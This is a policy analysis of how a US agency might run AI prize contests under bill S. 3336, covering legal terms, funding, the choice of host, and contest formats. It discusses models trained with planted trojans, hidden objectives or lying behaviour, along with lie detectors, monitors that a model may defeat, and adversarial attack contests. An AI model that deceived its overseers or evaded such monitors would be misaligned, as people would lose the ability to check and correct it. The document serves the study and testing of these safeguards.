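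There is a case for the rule, since taxpayers fund the purse and the sponsors of S. 3336 present the bill as a defence against foreign adversaries. But a fault in a model is just as real if a foreign student finds it, and organisers have some room to include foreign entrants. The rule restricts only who can win a cash purse, so anyone could enter and appear on a leaderboard, although it would be awkward to give the purse to a runner-up because the best entry came from abroad. In 2017 Congress replaced "prize" in the eligibility clause with "cash prize purse", so a medal seems to be open to anyone, and judging by the Royal Agricultural Society's records, some entrants would probably care more about a medal than the money. A foundation could also pay foreign winners separately, from its own funds and under its own rules. Agency lawyers may read the statute more strictly, so organisers should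 check with them before publishing the notice.

Entrants may use federal facilities and consult federal employees if the agency makes both available to all entrants on an equitable basis. This could be the most useful clause in the statute for a contest on large models, because it lets the host provide students with government computing time they could not afford themselves.

### Liability, ownership and judges

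Entrants must accept the risks of taking part and waive claims against the government, its contractors and its suppliers, except for wilful misconduct. They must also carry liability insurance, or show that they could pay for damage, in amounts that the agency sets. These terms make sense for a race between driverless trucks, but in a contest run on a server, the cost of insurance would mostly keep students out. The agency should use its power to waive the insurance requirement.

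The waiver of claims does not protect entrants, so anyone who attacks a commercial model still needs its owner's permission. The government also takes no responsibility for whether entrants obey export controls or other federal laws. The organiser of a robustness contest therefore has to get the model owner's written consent before the attacks begin.

The government gains no rights in an entry unless the entrant consents in writing, though it may negotiate a licence. If Homeland Security pays $1 million for a defence that protects baggage scanners, it can't install that defence without a further agreement. It could ask for a licence in the entry terms, but a company with a valuable product might then stay away. For interpretability prizes, publication matters more than a licence, because a result is useful mainly when other researchers can build on it. The statute doesn't require winners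 to publish, so the contest rules would have to.

Companies may also fear that an agency will leak what they submit. The agency can't make them waive claims over its own unauthorised use or disclosure of their trade secrets, which gives them some protection when a model or defence is stored on a government server.

Judges may come from outside the government, but they may not work for a registered entrant, have a personal or financial interest in one, or have family or financial ties to an individual who has registered. These rules are hard to satisfy in interpretability, because a few companies employ much of the talent and fund some of the academics. If those companies enter, their staff and any professors who own their shares can't judge, and professors whose laboratories depend on their grants probably can't either. If the companies provide judges instead of entering, the panel will know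 more but the competition will be weaker. The agency won't know which judges are disqualified until registration closes, so it should recruit alternates.

The statute doesn't mention ordinary academic connections, such as having supervised an entrant's doctorate. Agencies have to write guidelines on balanced and transparent judging, which should address these connections. The FTC contest's rules illustrate the detail required. They count anyone who shares a person's home for at least three months of the year as a member of that person's household.

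Panels that only judge competition entries are exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires outside advisers to the government to meet in public. A panel that also helps choose the topic would seem to lose the exemption, so an agency using the same experts for both jobs should appoint them separately for each.

### Paying the purse

An agency may not announce a competition until Congress has appropriated all the prize money or an outside source has committed it in writing. If Congress passed S. 3336 without an appropriation, the Secretary would have to find the money in the department's existing budget or raise it from outside sources before announcing a cash prize for either competition.

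Gradual funding causes a milder version of the same problem. If Congress appropriates $2 million a year, the department can't announce a $10 million purse in the first year on the expectation of four more appropriations. It can save up for one, because prize money under the statute doesn't expire. But the statute doesn't give running costs the same protection, so money for staff and computing could lapse in the meantime.

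The agency may request and accept contributions to the purse or the running costs from companies, non-profits, states and other federal agencies, but it may not give donors special consideration. The statute does not bar donors from entering, and a contest in which an AI company funds the purse, supplies the test model and wins would look bad even if every score were correct. The simplest precaution is to refuse money from anyone who intends to compete.

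The agency head must approve awards of more than $1 million in one competition. An agency offering a purse above $50 million must give written notice to two congressional committees and then wait 30 days. S. 3336 authorises $10 million for both competitions together, so only the approval rule would matter.

Every two years the Director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) must report to Congress on competitions held under the statute. CSET's count of all federal competitions stops in 2020, so these reports are the official source for later totals. They must also list each competition's staffing and spending, and explain why a prize was preferable to a grant or contract. Since agencies are accounting for their own choices, the explanations deserve some scepticism.

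### Choosing a host

S. 3336 gives the job to Homeland Security, but three other agencies could make a claim to it.

| Possible host | Expertise | Computing for entrants | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Airports, borders and critical infrastructure | Would probably have to rent it | A $1.5 million contest in 2017 for software that finds threats in airport body scans |
| NSF | Academic computer science, much of which it funds | The National AI Research Resource pilot, which shares computing from agencies and companies | Mostly grants, which outside experts review |
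| NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Measurement and the testing of AI models | Modest | Tested trojan detectors for the TrojAI programme |
| DARPA | Interpretability, robustness and control, through AI Forge | Company-scale computing, through AI Forge | Driverless-car races from 2004; the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025 |

Homeland Security has an advantage in running a robustness contest about scanners, because its staff know what a smuggler can get at and what problems a false alarm causes. They have less to offer on interpretability, where the difficult part is building a test that bad explanations fail, and NIST is better placed to do that.

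The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the obvious part of NIST to run a contest, but its legal basis is weak. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the Center, which began as the AI Safety Institute, has no formal authorisation from Congress, and that the Commerce Secretary renamed it in 2025. The draft act would authorise $100 million a year for the Center through fiscal 2029, fifty times the yearly average in S. 3336. A bill to put the Center into law cleared the House Science Committee on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until Congress passes such a bill, a Commerce Secretary could reorganise the Center again during a contest.

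Developers might show the Center models that they would not show the public, but contestants may not benefit. Under the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, which would also establish the Center by law, if a company volunteers material and deems it confidential, only the company and the Center could see it. The Center could perhaps run an entrant's tool on a closed model and return the score, but it could not give the entrant the model's weights.

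DARPA could instead use 10 U.S.C. 4025, the Department of Defense's own prize authority, because the general statute leaves other prize powers intact. That law has no equivalent of the citizenship clause, so DARPA can write eligibility rules to fit the contest. However, it covers only research with possible military uses. A finding about widely used language models would easily qualify, but a defence for a bank's fraud detector might not. DARPA would also be judging some teams that it already pays through AI Forge.

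A joint competition looks better than one run by a single agency. The general statute lets several agency heads cooperate, so Homeland Security could provide the application and the money while NIST builds the test models and scores the entries. The delegation clause in S. 3336 omits other federal agencies. The general statute probably makes up for this, but adding two words to the bill would remove the doubt.

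### The rival bills

The *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026*, from Senators Cory Booker, Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich, would make NSF the host. A House version, H.R. 7434, followed in February 2026 with the same plan. NSF would have 12 months to set up a programme of prizes for AI research in one or more of sixteen categories, from agriculture to quantum computing. Interpretability and robustness share the last category with privacy, bias and several other subjects. The bill requires only one contest, on cancer, with at least $10 million for each winner. Winners of other contests would receive at least $1 million each, but the bill does not authorise a specific sum for those prizes.

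Its measurement provisions are better drafted than those in S. 3336. NSF would have to publish a specific problem statement, clear targets, success metrics and validation protocols for each challenge. Organisers of an interpretability prize would therefore have to work out how to check an explanation before announcing the prize, or pick another subject if they couldn't. Homeland Security could adopt the same requirement without a change in the law.

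NSF would have to coordinate the programme with the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* reported in February 2026 that the committee had not met in public since President Trump took office. FedScoop also reports that an earlier version of the AI Grand Challenges Act failed to advance in either chamber in 2024.

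The Future of AI Innovation Act would have OSTP list priorities, which may include mechanistic interpretability (explaining a model through its internal workings) and robustness against foreign adversaries. The Commerce and Transportation Secretaries and the head of NSF, but not Homeland Security, could then run prize competitions or make other research investments in those priorities. The bill repeats the citizenship rule and adds a stricter requirement that all research for these investments take place in the United States. Read literally, this would prevent an American company from entering with its London team.

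The same bill would require the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to study whether the technologies that won past federal prizes would have appeared without them, and whether a grant or contract would have produced something similar. The report would be due 540 days after enactment. If the bills passed together, Homeland Security would have to launch its competitions about nine months before Congress received the report.

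*H.R. 9506*, which two House Republicans introduced on 29 June 2026, would make OSTP responsible for establishing an AI prize programme. OSTP coordinates policy and has no laboratories, so it would presumably need another agency to do the testing. LegiScan's *US Congress HB9506* lists the bill's referral to the House Science Committee as the last action. Representative Ted Lieu's American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516) also contains a section on AI prizes.

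These bills face the same 3 January 2027 deadline as S. 3336. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reported that the Senate left for its pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package, and that Maria Cantwell could return as chair of the Commerce Committee if Democrats won the chamber. Democrats won it, and Cantwell is a sponsor of the Future of AI Innovation Act. That bill probably has the best prospects of the rival bills in the next Congress, and advocates of an interpretability prize might find it easier to add a mandatory contest to it than to pass a separate bill.

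### From enactment to the report

Under S. 3336, the Secretary has 270 days, or about nine months, to start the competition. A serious competition needs perhaps 12 to 18 months, and the report to Congress is due within 180 days after that. Congress would therefore learn what the competition achieved about 27 to 33 months after enactment.

If a reintroduced bill became law on 1 July 2027, the competitions would have to begin by 27 March 2028. A contest of 12 to 18 months would then end between March and September 2029, and the report would be due between September 2029 and March 2030. If the new bill kept the old funding period, the authorisation would run out on 30 September 2030, six to twelve months after the report was due. The department would have hardly any time to run a second contest using what it had learned from the first.

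Nine months is also a short time to prepare the competition. The department has to choose an application, consult the officials on the bill's list, hire an administrator, recruit judges, and build test models whose faults are neither obvious nor impossible to find. Somebody then has to try the test before entrants do. A Secretary under pressure could argue that publishing a notice counts as having "commenced carrying out" the competition, and open it to entries later. That would be better than launching a bad test on time, but it would delay the report further.

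AI developers now replace their leading models every few months. At one replacement every four months, the leading model would change three or four times during the contest and six to eight times between enactment and the report. How much this matters depends on the goal. An attack that works on one company's chatbot may be useless after the next release, and if the company withdraws the old version, nobody can repeat the winning result. A method for finding trojans may stay useful much longer if it works on many kinds of network. Airport scanners change more slowly than chatbots, so a defence for them would also stay useful for longer.

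Short rounds would reduce the problem. Three five-month rounds, with a month between them for scoring, would take 17 months. The organisers could announce each round as a separate competition once they had the money for it, which suits a department that receives $2 million a year. If the first round counted as "the first prize competition" in the bill, the report would be due about a year earlier than after a single 17-month contest, though it would cover less. However, five-month rounds favour teams that already have a method. Those teams would have time to look for faults in a new model with an existing tool, but most basic research would need a longer contest or a grant.

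The organisers should also be able to replace the test model between rounds. The notice could specify a class of model instead of naming one, for example the most downloaded open-weight model below a certain size on a date shortly before each round. The organisers would plant new faults of the same types in whichever model qualified. They would also need to keep one older model in every round to tell whether better scores came from better methods or from an easier model. Each replacement means building and checking the planted faults again, and the money for that comes out of the same small budget as the prizes.

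## Making interpretability measurable enough to award a prize

Under the general prize statute, an agency could probably let a panel award an interpretability prize to the explanation it finds most convincing. That would be a mistake, because a convincing explanation can still be false.

Suppose a luggage scanner's model has learned to flag a faint line that one machine leaves along the edge of each image. An entrant claims instead that the model flags any bag containing a long, thin, dense shape. She tests her claim on 1,000 scans, in which all the knives went through that machine, and it predicts the model's decision every time. Both explanations fit all 1,000 scans, and her error shows up only when a knife goes through a different machine and the model doesn't flag it.

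Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the same complaint about simple models built to explain complicated ones. According to IAPA's *Stop Gambling with Black Box and Explainable Models on High-Stakes Decisions*, an article from an Australian association of analysts, such a model may reproduce the original's outputs without using the same information. She argues that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, users can trust neither the explanations nor the original model.

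A prize therefore needs to test explanations for truth or usefulness. Organisers can test truth by comparing an explanation with a fact about the model that they know by other means. They can test usefulness by measuring whether the explanation helps someone do a task better, such as finding a fault. An explanation can pass one test and fail the other. A complete list of the model's weights is true but useless, for example, and a rough rule about long, thin shapes may help a guard even though the model doesn't follow it.

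### Planted faults

The most direct way to test whether an interpretability finding is true is to plant the right answer in the model beforehand. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at a machine-learning security conference, for which the MIT-based organisers planted 16 trojans in an image classifier. A smiley emoji pasted onto any picture made the model label it "bullfrog", and a piggy bank with the texture of jellybeans was labelled "ruler". Other triggers were everyday objects, such as a fork, which could produce the label "cicada".

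The organisers published 12 of the triggers and kept four secret. For each published trojan, each entrant used their method to produce ten pictures or captions meant to reveal the trigger. The organisers then asked 100 hired workers to pick the trigger from eight options. With the best earlier method, workers had chosen correctly 49% of the time. The organisers offered $4,000 and co-authorship of the final report to the best entry that beat this record, according to the contest's rules page, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*.

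A worker who guesses will be right one time in eight, so the baseline is 12.5%. If workers recognised the trigger in a share k of cases and guessed in the rest, their accuracy of 49% gives k + (1 − k)/8 = 0.49, so k is about 42%.

The score also has a sampling error. If the 1,200 answers (100 workers, 12 questions each) were independent, the standard error of a score p would be √(p(1 − p)/1,200). At 49% that is 1.4 percentage points, for a 95% margin of about 2.8 points either way. But each worker's answers are correlated, because some workers study the pictures carefully and others click at random, so another answer from the same person adds less information than one from a new person. The usual correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 12 and an assumed ρ of 0.2, the 1,200 answers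 are equivalent to 375 independent ones, and the margin grows to about 5 points.

This is a problem for any rule that pays for beating a record. Suppose the old method's true rate is 49%. A new method that is exactly as good will score above 49% about half the time, and if four such methods compete, the chance that at least one sets a "record" is about 94%. Organisers can require a minimum margin or retest the leading entry with new workers. The sample of trojans is also small, at 12, and more workers won't help with that. A method that does well on those 12 might fail on others.

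Four entries to this part of the contest qualified, and one from Yun and colleagues set a new record. All four teams knew the 12 published triggers while developing their methods, so the four secret trojans were a fairer test. Entrants could use any method but had only one guess per trojan, and everyone who identified a given trojan split $1,000. Of five entries, two found all four triggers, two found three and one found one. Someone had to decide that "flowerpot" was close enough to "potted plant", and contest rules should specify in advance how close a guess must be.

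These are good results for a small contest. One secret trojan, triggered by a chair, worked on only 17.6% of pictures, yet four of the five entries found it. But both teams with perfect scores compared the infected model with a clean one, and an airport that buys a scanner may have no clean copy. Its staff also won't have a list of eight possible faults. The trojans triggered by a texture or style remained hard to find, even though the organisers had published them.

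### Predicting behaviour from internals

Organisers don't need to plant a weakness in a model if they can measure one that arose naturally and ask entrants to predict it. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a contest, using models that competed in the AI Mathematical Olympiad, an annual competition for AI systems on hard mathematics problems. Some of these models solve a problem by sound reasoning, and others rely on a pattern that fails when the problem changes slightly.

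An entry receives a problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will still succeed after the change. The organisers know the answer because mathematicians have rewritten each problem as a template. For example, one problem gives the three side lengths of a triangle, and a short program computes the right answer for any suitable lengths. The organisers can generate as many versions as they like and record where each model goes wrong. The score is the share of correct predictions on a hidden test set.

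The definition of success needs to be consistent. The task description says a robust model solves every altered version, but the scoring formula counts a model as robust unless it fails most of them, so a model that fails 40% would pass. The organisers intend to leave out unclear cases, which should remove many like this, but a government rulebook with two definitions would invite a dispute over the prize money.

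Štefánik and colleagues tried two simple methods on a sample of the data from one model, where guessing would score 50%. A classifier based on the model's internal activity scored 58% (±7.5 points). Another, based on signs of the model's confidence as it reasoned, scored 69% (±10 points). So the task is possible but far from solved, and the method that used the internals more directly did worse.

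The test set will have 240 cases, made from 30 problems and at least eight models. If the cases were independent, a score of 69% would have a margin of about 6 points. If every model found the same problems tricky, the test would be closer to 30 independent cases, with a margin of about 17 points. An entry might also mark one model down every time because that model is usually brittle, without examining its reasoning. The organisers could detect this by reporting the score of a baseline that uses only the model's name.

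Cash was a minor part of what the contest offered. When the organisers wrote their proposal, a sponsor had yet to confirm the $500 prize for the best method in each of two tracks. They also offered teams up to 10,000 hours on advanced chips, worth up to $30,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. According to the contest website, Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, anyone could enter, and a separate track used models small enough for less wealthy groups to study. The final leaderboard was due on 1 December 2026, but no results had surfaced by early that month.

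### Liars and lie detectors

Another way to keep entrants honest is to have one team build the faults and another, which knows nothing about them, look for them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried this on a small scale. One team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four other teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams with access to the training data found it.

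Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, has turned the idea into a public contest. Nine teams produced datasets of statements by language models, some of them lies, and other teams built tools to detect the lies. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* explains that the blinded design makes the detecting teams show that their tools can reveal deception nobody told them about. The detection contest, described on Cadenza Labs' page *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), offered $50,000 in prizes and required entrants to let the organisers publish their code under an open-source licence.

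The organisers define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. To find out what it believes, they ask it the same question repeatedly without pressure to deceive. If it consistently answers that Fiji is a country, but says under pressure that Fiji is a brand of bottled water, they label the answer given under pressure a lie.

Each detector gives every statement a score, and the main measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest statement. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The contest had a black-box track and a white-box track because the organisers wanted to know how much detection improves with access to a model's internals.

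EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that led for most of the month, published the scores on the two practice datasets, Iris and Notus. Averaged over three families of models, they were:

| Detector | Reads the suspect's internals? | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' judge, a second language model | No | 0.961 | 0.556 |
| Organisers' best internal probe | Yes | 0.746 | 0.543 |
| EleutherAI, black-box | No | 0.966 | 0.885 |
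| EleutherAI, white-box | Yes | 0.987 | 0.903 |

Access to the internals added about 0.02 on each dataset. A team from Groningen overtook EleutherAI on the last day with about 0.97 in the white-box track and 0.95 in the black-box track, again a gap of about 0.02. Hidden datasets would decide the final ranking. Still, the contest was meant to show the value of looking inside models, and doing so hardly helped on the practice data. On Iris, the organisers' own judge had already left little room for improvement.

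The white-box track may also have had a technical fault. The organisers trained ordinary models to lie using adapters, small sets of extra weights added to the original ones. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), a later analysis of the hidden datasets, reports that after a correction to the contest software on 22 July, it remains unclear whether the official runs had applied the adapters to one family of models when entrants read its internals. If they had not, those entrants were looking for lies in the original models, which had not been trained to lie. Organisers can guard against this by including one case where the internal difference is so large that any working setup will find it.

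The definition of a lie caused a different problem. EleutherAI points to a model that announced it would give a deceptive answer as part of the exercise, then said that Ankara is in Luxembourg. The benchmark behind the contest's definition labels this deceptive, although the answer could hardly have fooled anyone after that announcement. An agency that wants to catch a model misleading its staff would need to add intent to the definition, but there is no agreed way to measure a model's intent.

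### Expert judgement

The American credit-scoring company FICO ran the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge with several partners in 2018. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), by a Duke team that took part, calls it the first public contest on explainable machine learning. Entrants received real loan data and had to build an accurate model and explain it.

The organisers tested usefulness as well as accuracy. FICO announced that the winning explanations scored highest for how much they helped a data scientist who could not see the model's prediction, taking into account how long she needed to go through them. This is better than asking whether she likes an explanation, but it doesn't test whether the explanation is true of the model, because she could learn from it something correct about borrowers that the model doesn't use.

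*Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI* (2019), by Rudin, who was on the Duke team, and the historian Joanna Radin, recounts that entrants were supposed to create a complicated black box and explain how it worked. The Duke team instead submitted a model that a person could follow from start to finish, and FICO gave the team a recognition award. The paper uses the episode to argue that people often use black boxes when they don't need to.

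How far this lesson extends depends on the data. The team's paper, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), notes that each of the 23 facts about a borrower already meant something to a human reader. On data like that, most methods are about equally accurate, including transparent ones. A pixel in a luggage scan means nothing by itself, so the model has to form its own representation of a knife from thousands of pixels. The Duke approach would suit a bank's credit model much better than a scanner or a chatbot.

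Experts are most useful for noticing what a score leaves out. At FICO's contest, for example, an expert panel could see that an entry deserved some recognition even though it broke the rules. But two panels may disagree, and neither can show that the other is wrong. The optional phases in S. 3336 would at least let a government contest accept both kinds of entry.

### Open proposals

Some problems are too immature for any test. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, offered prizes for ideas on eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report honestly what it knows. For example, a model might use a camera to guard a diamond. A thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens, and the model has enough information to detect this. A person watching the screen will still think the diamond is safe, and training that rewards the model for answers she believes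 may teach it to say the diamond is safe.

Entrants wrote proposals, and researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) looked for counterexamples in which each one would fail. ARC reports that it received 197 proposals and gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. According to an earlier announcement, *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, ARC would also have given Holden Karnofsky $15,000, but he was ineligible because he sat on its board.

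The prizes produced many ideas but no solution. ARC later turned to the mathematical question of when one may assume that two quantities are independent, which it described as central to its approach. The contest may have helped more by drawing people into the field than by advancing the problem. Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round and might have gone into the field anyway, later co-wrote Liars' Bench, the benchmark on which Aletheia's Quest bases its definition of lying.

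ARC's method is fair only if the organisers are good at finding counterexamples. An entrant whose proposal fails can see exactly why, but a proposal may survive because the judges missed its flaw. Reading essays also takes a lot of expert time. An earlier series of AI alignment prizes drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries over four rounds, and its organisers mentioned the time it took them and the prize's lack of prestige. This format would help Homeland Security find people cheaply, but it would be a poor way to buy results.

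### Paying for the test first

Every format that uses a score depends on a good test, and building the test may deserve more money than winning the competition. In *Red Team*, its call for teams to create the lying models' datasets, Cadenza Labs promised each accepted team $10,000 and up to $2,000 in computing. Teams that met an agreed specification could receive another $15,000. If all nine teams did, the payments came to $225,000, excluding computing, which is four and a half times the prize money for the detectors.

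Other sponsors have offered prizes for the tests themselves. SafeBench, a contest run by the Center for AI Safety with money from Schmidt Sciences, paid $250,000 for new ways to measure the safety of AI models. In 2025 it awarded three first prizes of $50,000 and five second prizes of $20,000. One first prize went to BackdoorLLM, a set of tests for trojans in language models that the organisers of a planted-fault contest could use directly.

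The Inverse Scaling Prize, which a group of academic and independent researchers launched in 2022, offered $250,000 for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. The organisers awarded eleven third prizes of $5,000 but no grand or second prizes, because no entry was good enough. Researchers at Google soon tried the eleven tasks on a larger model and found that performance still fell steadily with size on only four, which shows that a valid winning test can become outdated within months.

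Someone also has to judge the tests. A sensible check for interpretability is to run each proposed test on a false explanation written to sound convincing, and to reject the test if that explanation scores well. The sponsor should do this before paying for a test, and certainly before offering a much larger prize for the highest score on it.

### Winning without looking inside

The results of Aletheia's Quest suggest that entrants will find ways to win most of these formats without understanding the model. EleutherAI's best detector was largely a fact-checker. A separate language model answered the question, rewrote the tested model's reply as a list of claims, and judged whether the reply was honest. Even in the white-box track, the internal probe contributed only when the conversation involved software tools and the separate model found no factual claim to check.

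EleutherAI also tested this shortcut on 120 trivia questions, half of which a model always answered correctly and half of which it always got wrong. The researchers paired every question with the same reply, an apology and a claim not to know the answer. The reply alone can't show whether the model is lying, but three judges still achieved AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. They seem to have relied on whether they could answer the question themselves, since language models are trained on much the same text and tend to be able to answer the same questions.

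Some entries were white-box only in a technical sense. Team JSR's *Aletheia's Quest white-box probe* read the internal activity of the judge instead of the model accused of lying. The mathematics contest has a similar loophole. An entry gets up to an hour per problem on eight powerful chips, so it could alter the problem, run the model on the new versions and count the failures without examining the model's internal activity.

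Other research so far also favours simple methods. When Anthropic compared ways of detecting lies, a model asked to classify its own statements averaged an AUROC of 0.82. The best technique, based on training for honesty, raised that only to 0.88, and methods that searched the model's internals for signs of truth did worse than either. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) found that even specially trained detectors barely beat ordinary prompting on unfamiliar kinds of lie. Each of the five internal probes that EleutherAI tested after the contest rated lies as more honest than true statements on at least one dataset.

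The shortcut is reasonable in a prize for lie detection, because an agency that wants to catch a lying model should welcome any method that works. S. 3336 also defines interpretability in a way that leaves room for black-box methods. But the bill calls for progress in the science of interpretability, and a fact-checker that beats every probe doesn't show how the suspect model works.

A better reply is that we should expect outside checks to fail in the cases that matter most. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* records the view that a monitor must be at least as capable as the model it checks, can't detect knowledge the model never expresses, and may fail if developers train the model against it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence. As one model gave its false answers more confidently, the AUROC of a black-box detector fell from 0.99 to 0.68,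 while that of a detector reading the model's internals stayed near 0.95. This comparison favors the internal detector, because the black-box detector used only statistics about the model's confidence. A judge that knew the right answer would probably have caught many of the same lies.

The organisers should pay for improvement over the best black-box result, measured on the same hidden cases. Aletheia's Quest did this in part by requiring an entry to beat all four of the organisers' baselines to win a final prize. But EleutherAI's black-box entry was far better than any baseline, so a stricter rule would pay white-box entrants only for how much they improve on the winner of the black-box track. Under that rule, they would have earned very little on the practice data, and a sponsor might be glad to save the money. The organisers would also need cases whose answers no outsider could look up,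 which they could create by, for instance, teaching a fact to the suspect model alone.

### Whether planted faults are a fair test

Conversely, a method may find planted faults easily and still miss natural ones. A trojan comes from deliberate training on one distinct trigger, so it may leave a clearer trace than a fault that builds up from millions of ordinary examples. The perfect scores in the MIT contest came from comparing the model with a clean copy, and no clean copy exists for a fault that was in the model from the beginning. Casper and colleagues accept that many natural faults will not resemble trojans, but defend the contest as a "basic sanity check".

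Planted faults can also be harder to detect than natural ones, or may be absent. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute found that many models trained to hide a belief may not hold it, so a detector that finds nothing could be correct. They built 13 models and read each one's written reasoning to confirm that it held the hidden belief. Detectors that use internal activity or word probabilities did much worse on these than on models instructed to lie. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements cleared, so guessing scores 0.50. The detectors' median balanced accuracy was 0.81 to 0.85 on the instructed models and 0.50 to 0.65 on the 13.

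A planted fault is therefore a fair test only if the organisers have first checked that the model has it. This is easy for a trojan, because they can add the trigger to an input and see whether the answer changes. For a belief or an objective, they need independent evidence, such as behaviour on new tasks that only a model with that belief or objective would show. Before the contest, they should drop any fault that fails the check, however much it cost to build.

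Even then, failing the test is more informative than passing it. If a method can't find a strong, verified trojan, there is little reason to trust it with a subtle natural fault, but a method that does find the trojan still needs a harder test. Organisers could make the test harder by planting faults in several ways and keeping at least one type completely hidden from entrants. They could also include natural faults found through ordinary testing, as the mathematics contest does, and check whether the same methods rank highest on both kinds. If the rankings differ, planted faults are a poor guide to natural ones, and the agency should find that out in a cheap first round.

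### Fitting the formats to the bill

No format does well on all three of the considerations that S. 3336 lists for judging interpretability entries.

| Format | Broad principles | Practical value | Standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | Only if the method works on several models and types of fault | High, if the faults resemble ones the user fears | Good, since others can repeat the test |
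| Predicting behaviour | Good, if the hidden set includes new models | High for a buyer choosing between models | Good, once the labels are clear |
| Liars and detectors | Doubtful while probes fail on new kinds of lie | High for AI systems that report on their own work | Weak until people agree what a lie is |
| Expert judgement | Good, with a strong panel | Depends on who sits on it | Weak |
| Open proposals | Good | Low in the short run | Weak |
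| Paying for the test | Low by itself | Depends on the test | Best of the six |

The practical column is the easiest to score, so a contest that relied on scores alone would tend to favour it. A panel of experts could give a separate award for the most general finding, open only to entries that had already passed a planted-fault test. The panel would then be choosing among methods with some evidence of being correct. For a contest on airport scanners, people who know how smugglers work should design the planted faults.

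The consideration about standards fits a test better than entrants' research. An agency can require suppliers to use a well-made set of planted faults, whereas a discovery about neural networks would need years of further work before anyone could write it into a standard. The bill has no phase for building tests, although a generous reading of "interpretability frameworks" might include them. More simply, the Secretary could use the clause that allows contracts for the design of a competition to pay several independent teams to build the faults before announcing the prize.

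## Running contests between attacks and defences

Organisers of a contest for robust models can invite attackers to compete as well, and rank each defence by how well it withstands their attacks. They can't rely on planted faults, because they would need to know every attack a model might face. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) that independent attackers provide a more realistic test than researchers evaluating their own defences, because the attackers want to win. The ranking then depends on who enters as an attacker, and on rules the organisers must write before they see any entries.

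### What the rules have to settle

Google Brain, a research group at Google, ran a contest in 2017 for NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference (Kurakin and colleagues). *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) sets out the rules of a successor for the 2018 conference. Brown, Carlini and colleagues designed a third contest, with no fixed end (*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, 2018). In all three, attackers tried to make a model mislabel photographs, but nearly all the other rules differed.

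| | NIPS 2017 | Adversarial Vision Challenge | Unrestricted Adversarial Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| What attackers could see | Nothing of the defence | The model's answers to 1,000 trial inputs per image | Everything, including the source code |
| What they could change | Each colour value, by at most 4 to 16 steps out of 255 | Anything, but smaller changes scored better | Anything, if human judges still agreed on what the picture showed |
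| If the model gave no answer | An error | A success for the attacker | Allowed, except on more than 20% of ordinary images |
| Score | Average over all attacks | Median size of the smallest successful change | One confident error and the defence was out |
| End | Fixed date | Fixed date | When a defence had survived for 90 days |

Organisers like a limit on colour changes because a program can enforce it. But a smuggler can't edit the scanner's image file, though she can lay a knife behind a laptop, which alters thousands of pixels by far more than the 2017 rules allowed. The difference matters because adversarial training (training a model on attacked inputs), the most dependable known defence, protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists this among the method's main limitations. Homeland Security would therefore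 have to base the contest on what smugglers do and, at least for the finalists, let attackers put real objects through a real scanner.

The rules also need to set a minimum accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives an artificial example that shows why. One classifier labels every ordinary input correctly, but a small change to any input makes it wrong, so its error under attack is 100%. Another gives the same answer to every input, so its error is 50% with or without an attack. A contest that scored only robustness would rank the second classifier higher, even though it is useless.

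The right minimum depends on the application. Brown and colleagues required correct answers on 80% of a secret set of ordinary pictures and let the model abstain on the rest. In an airport that screens 10,000 bags a day, a scanner that only just met this standard could send 2,000 of them to be searched by hand.

But abstaining is sometimes right. A scanner that flags a strange bag for a guard to check is working well, but the 2017 and 2018 rules would have counted that as a failure. Brown and colleagues let a model abstain on any attack and limited abstentions only on ordinary inputs, which is closer to what an airport would want. For chatbots, the equivalent of ordinary inputs is a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. The organisers would publish the maximum share of these requests that a model may refuse and disqualify any model that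 refuses more.

Giving attackers full access to the defence, including its weights, is the safer rule for the ranking that decides the prize money. An airport wouldn't publish its scanner's weights, but attackers can often train a similar model and practise on that, and a scanner stays in service long enough for details to leak. The organisers can report black-box results alongside the ranking for buyers who are confident that they can keep the details secret.

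### Average or worst case

Suppose two defences face three attacks, and each keeps the following percentage of its answers correct.

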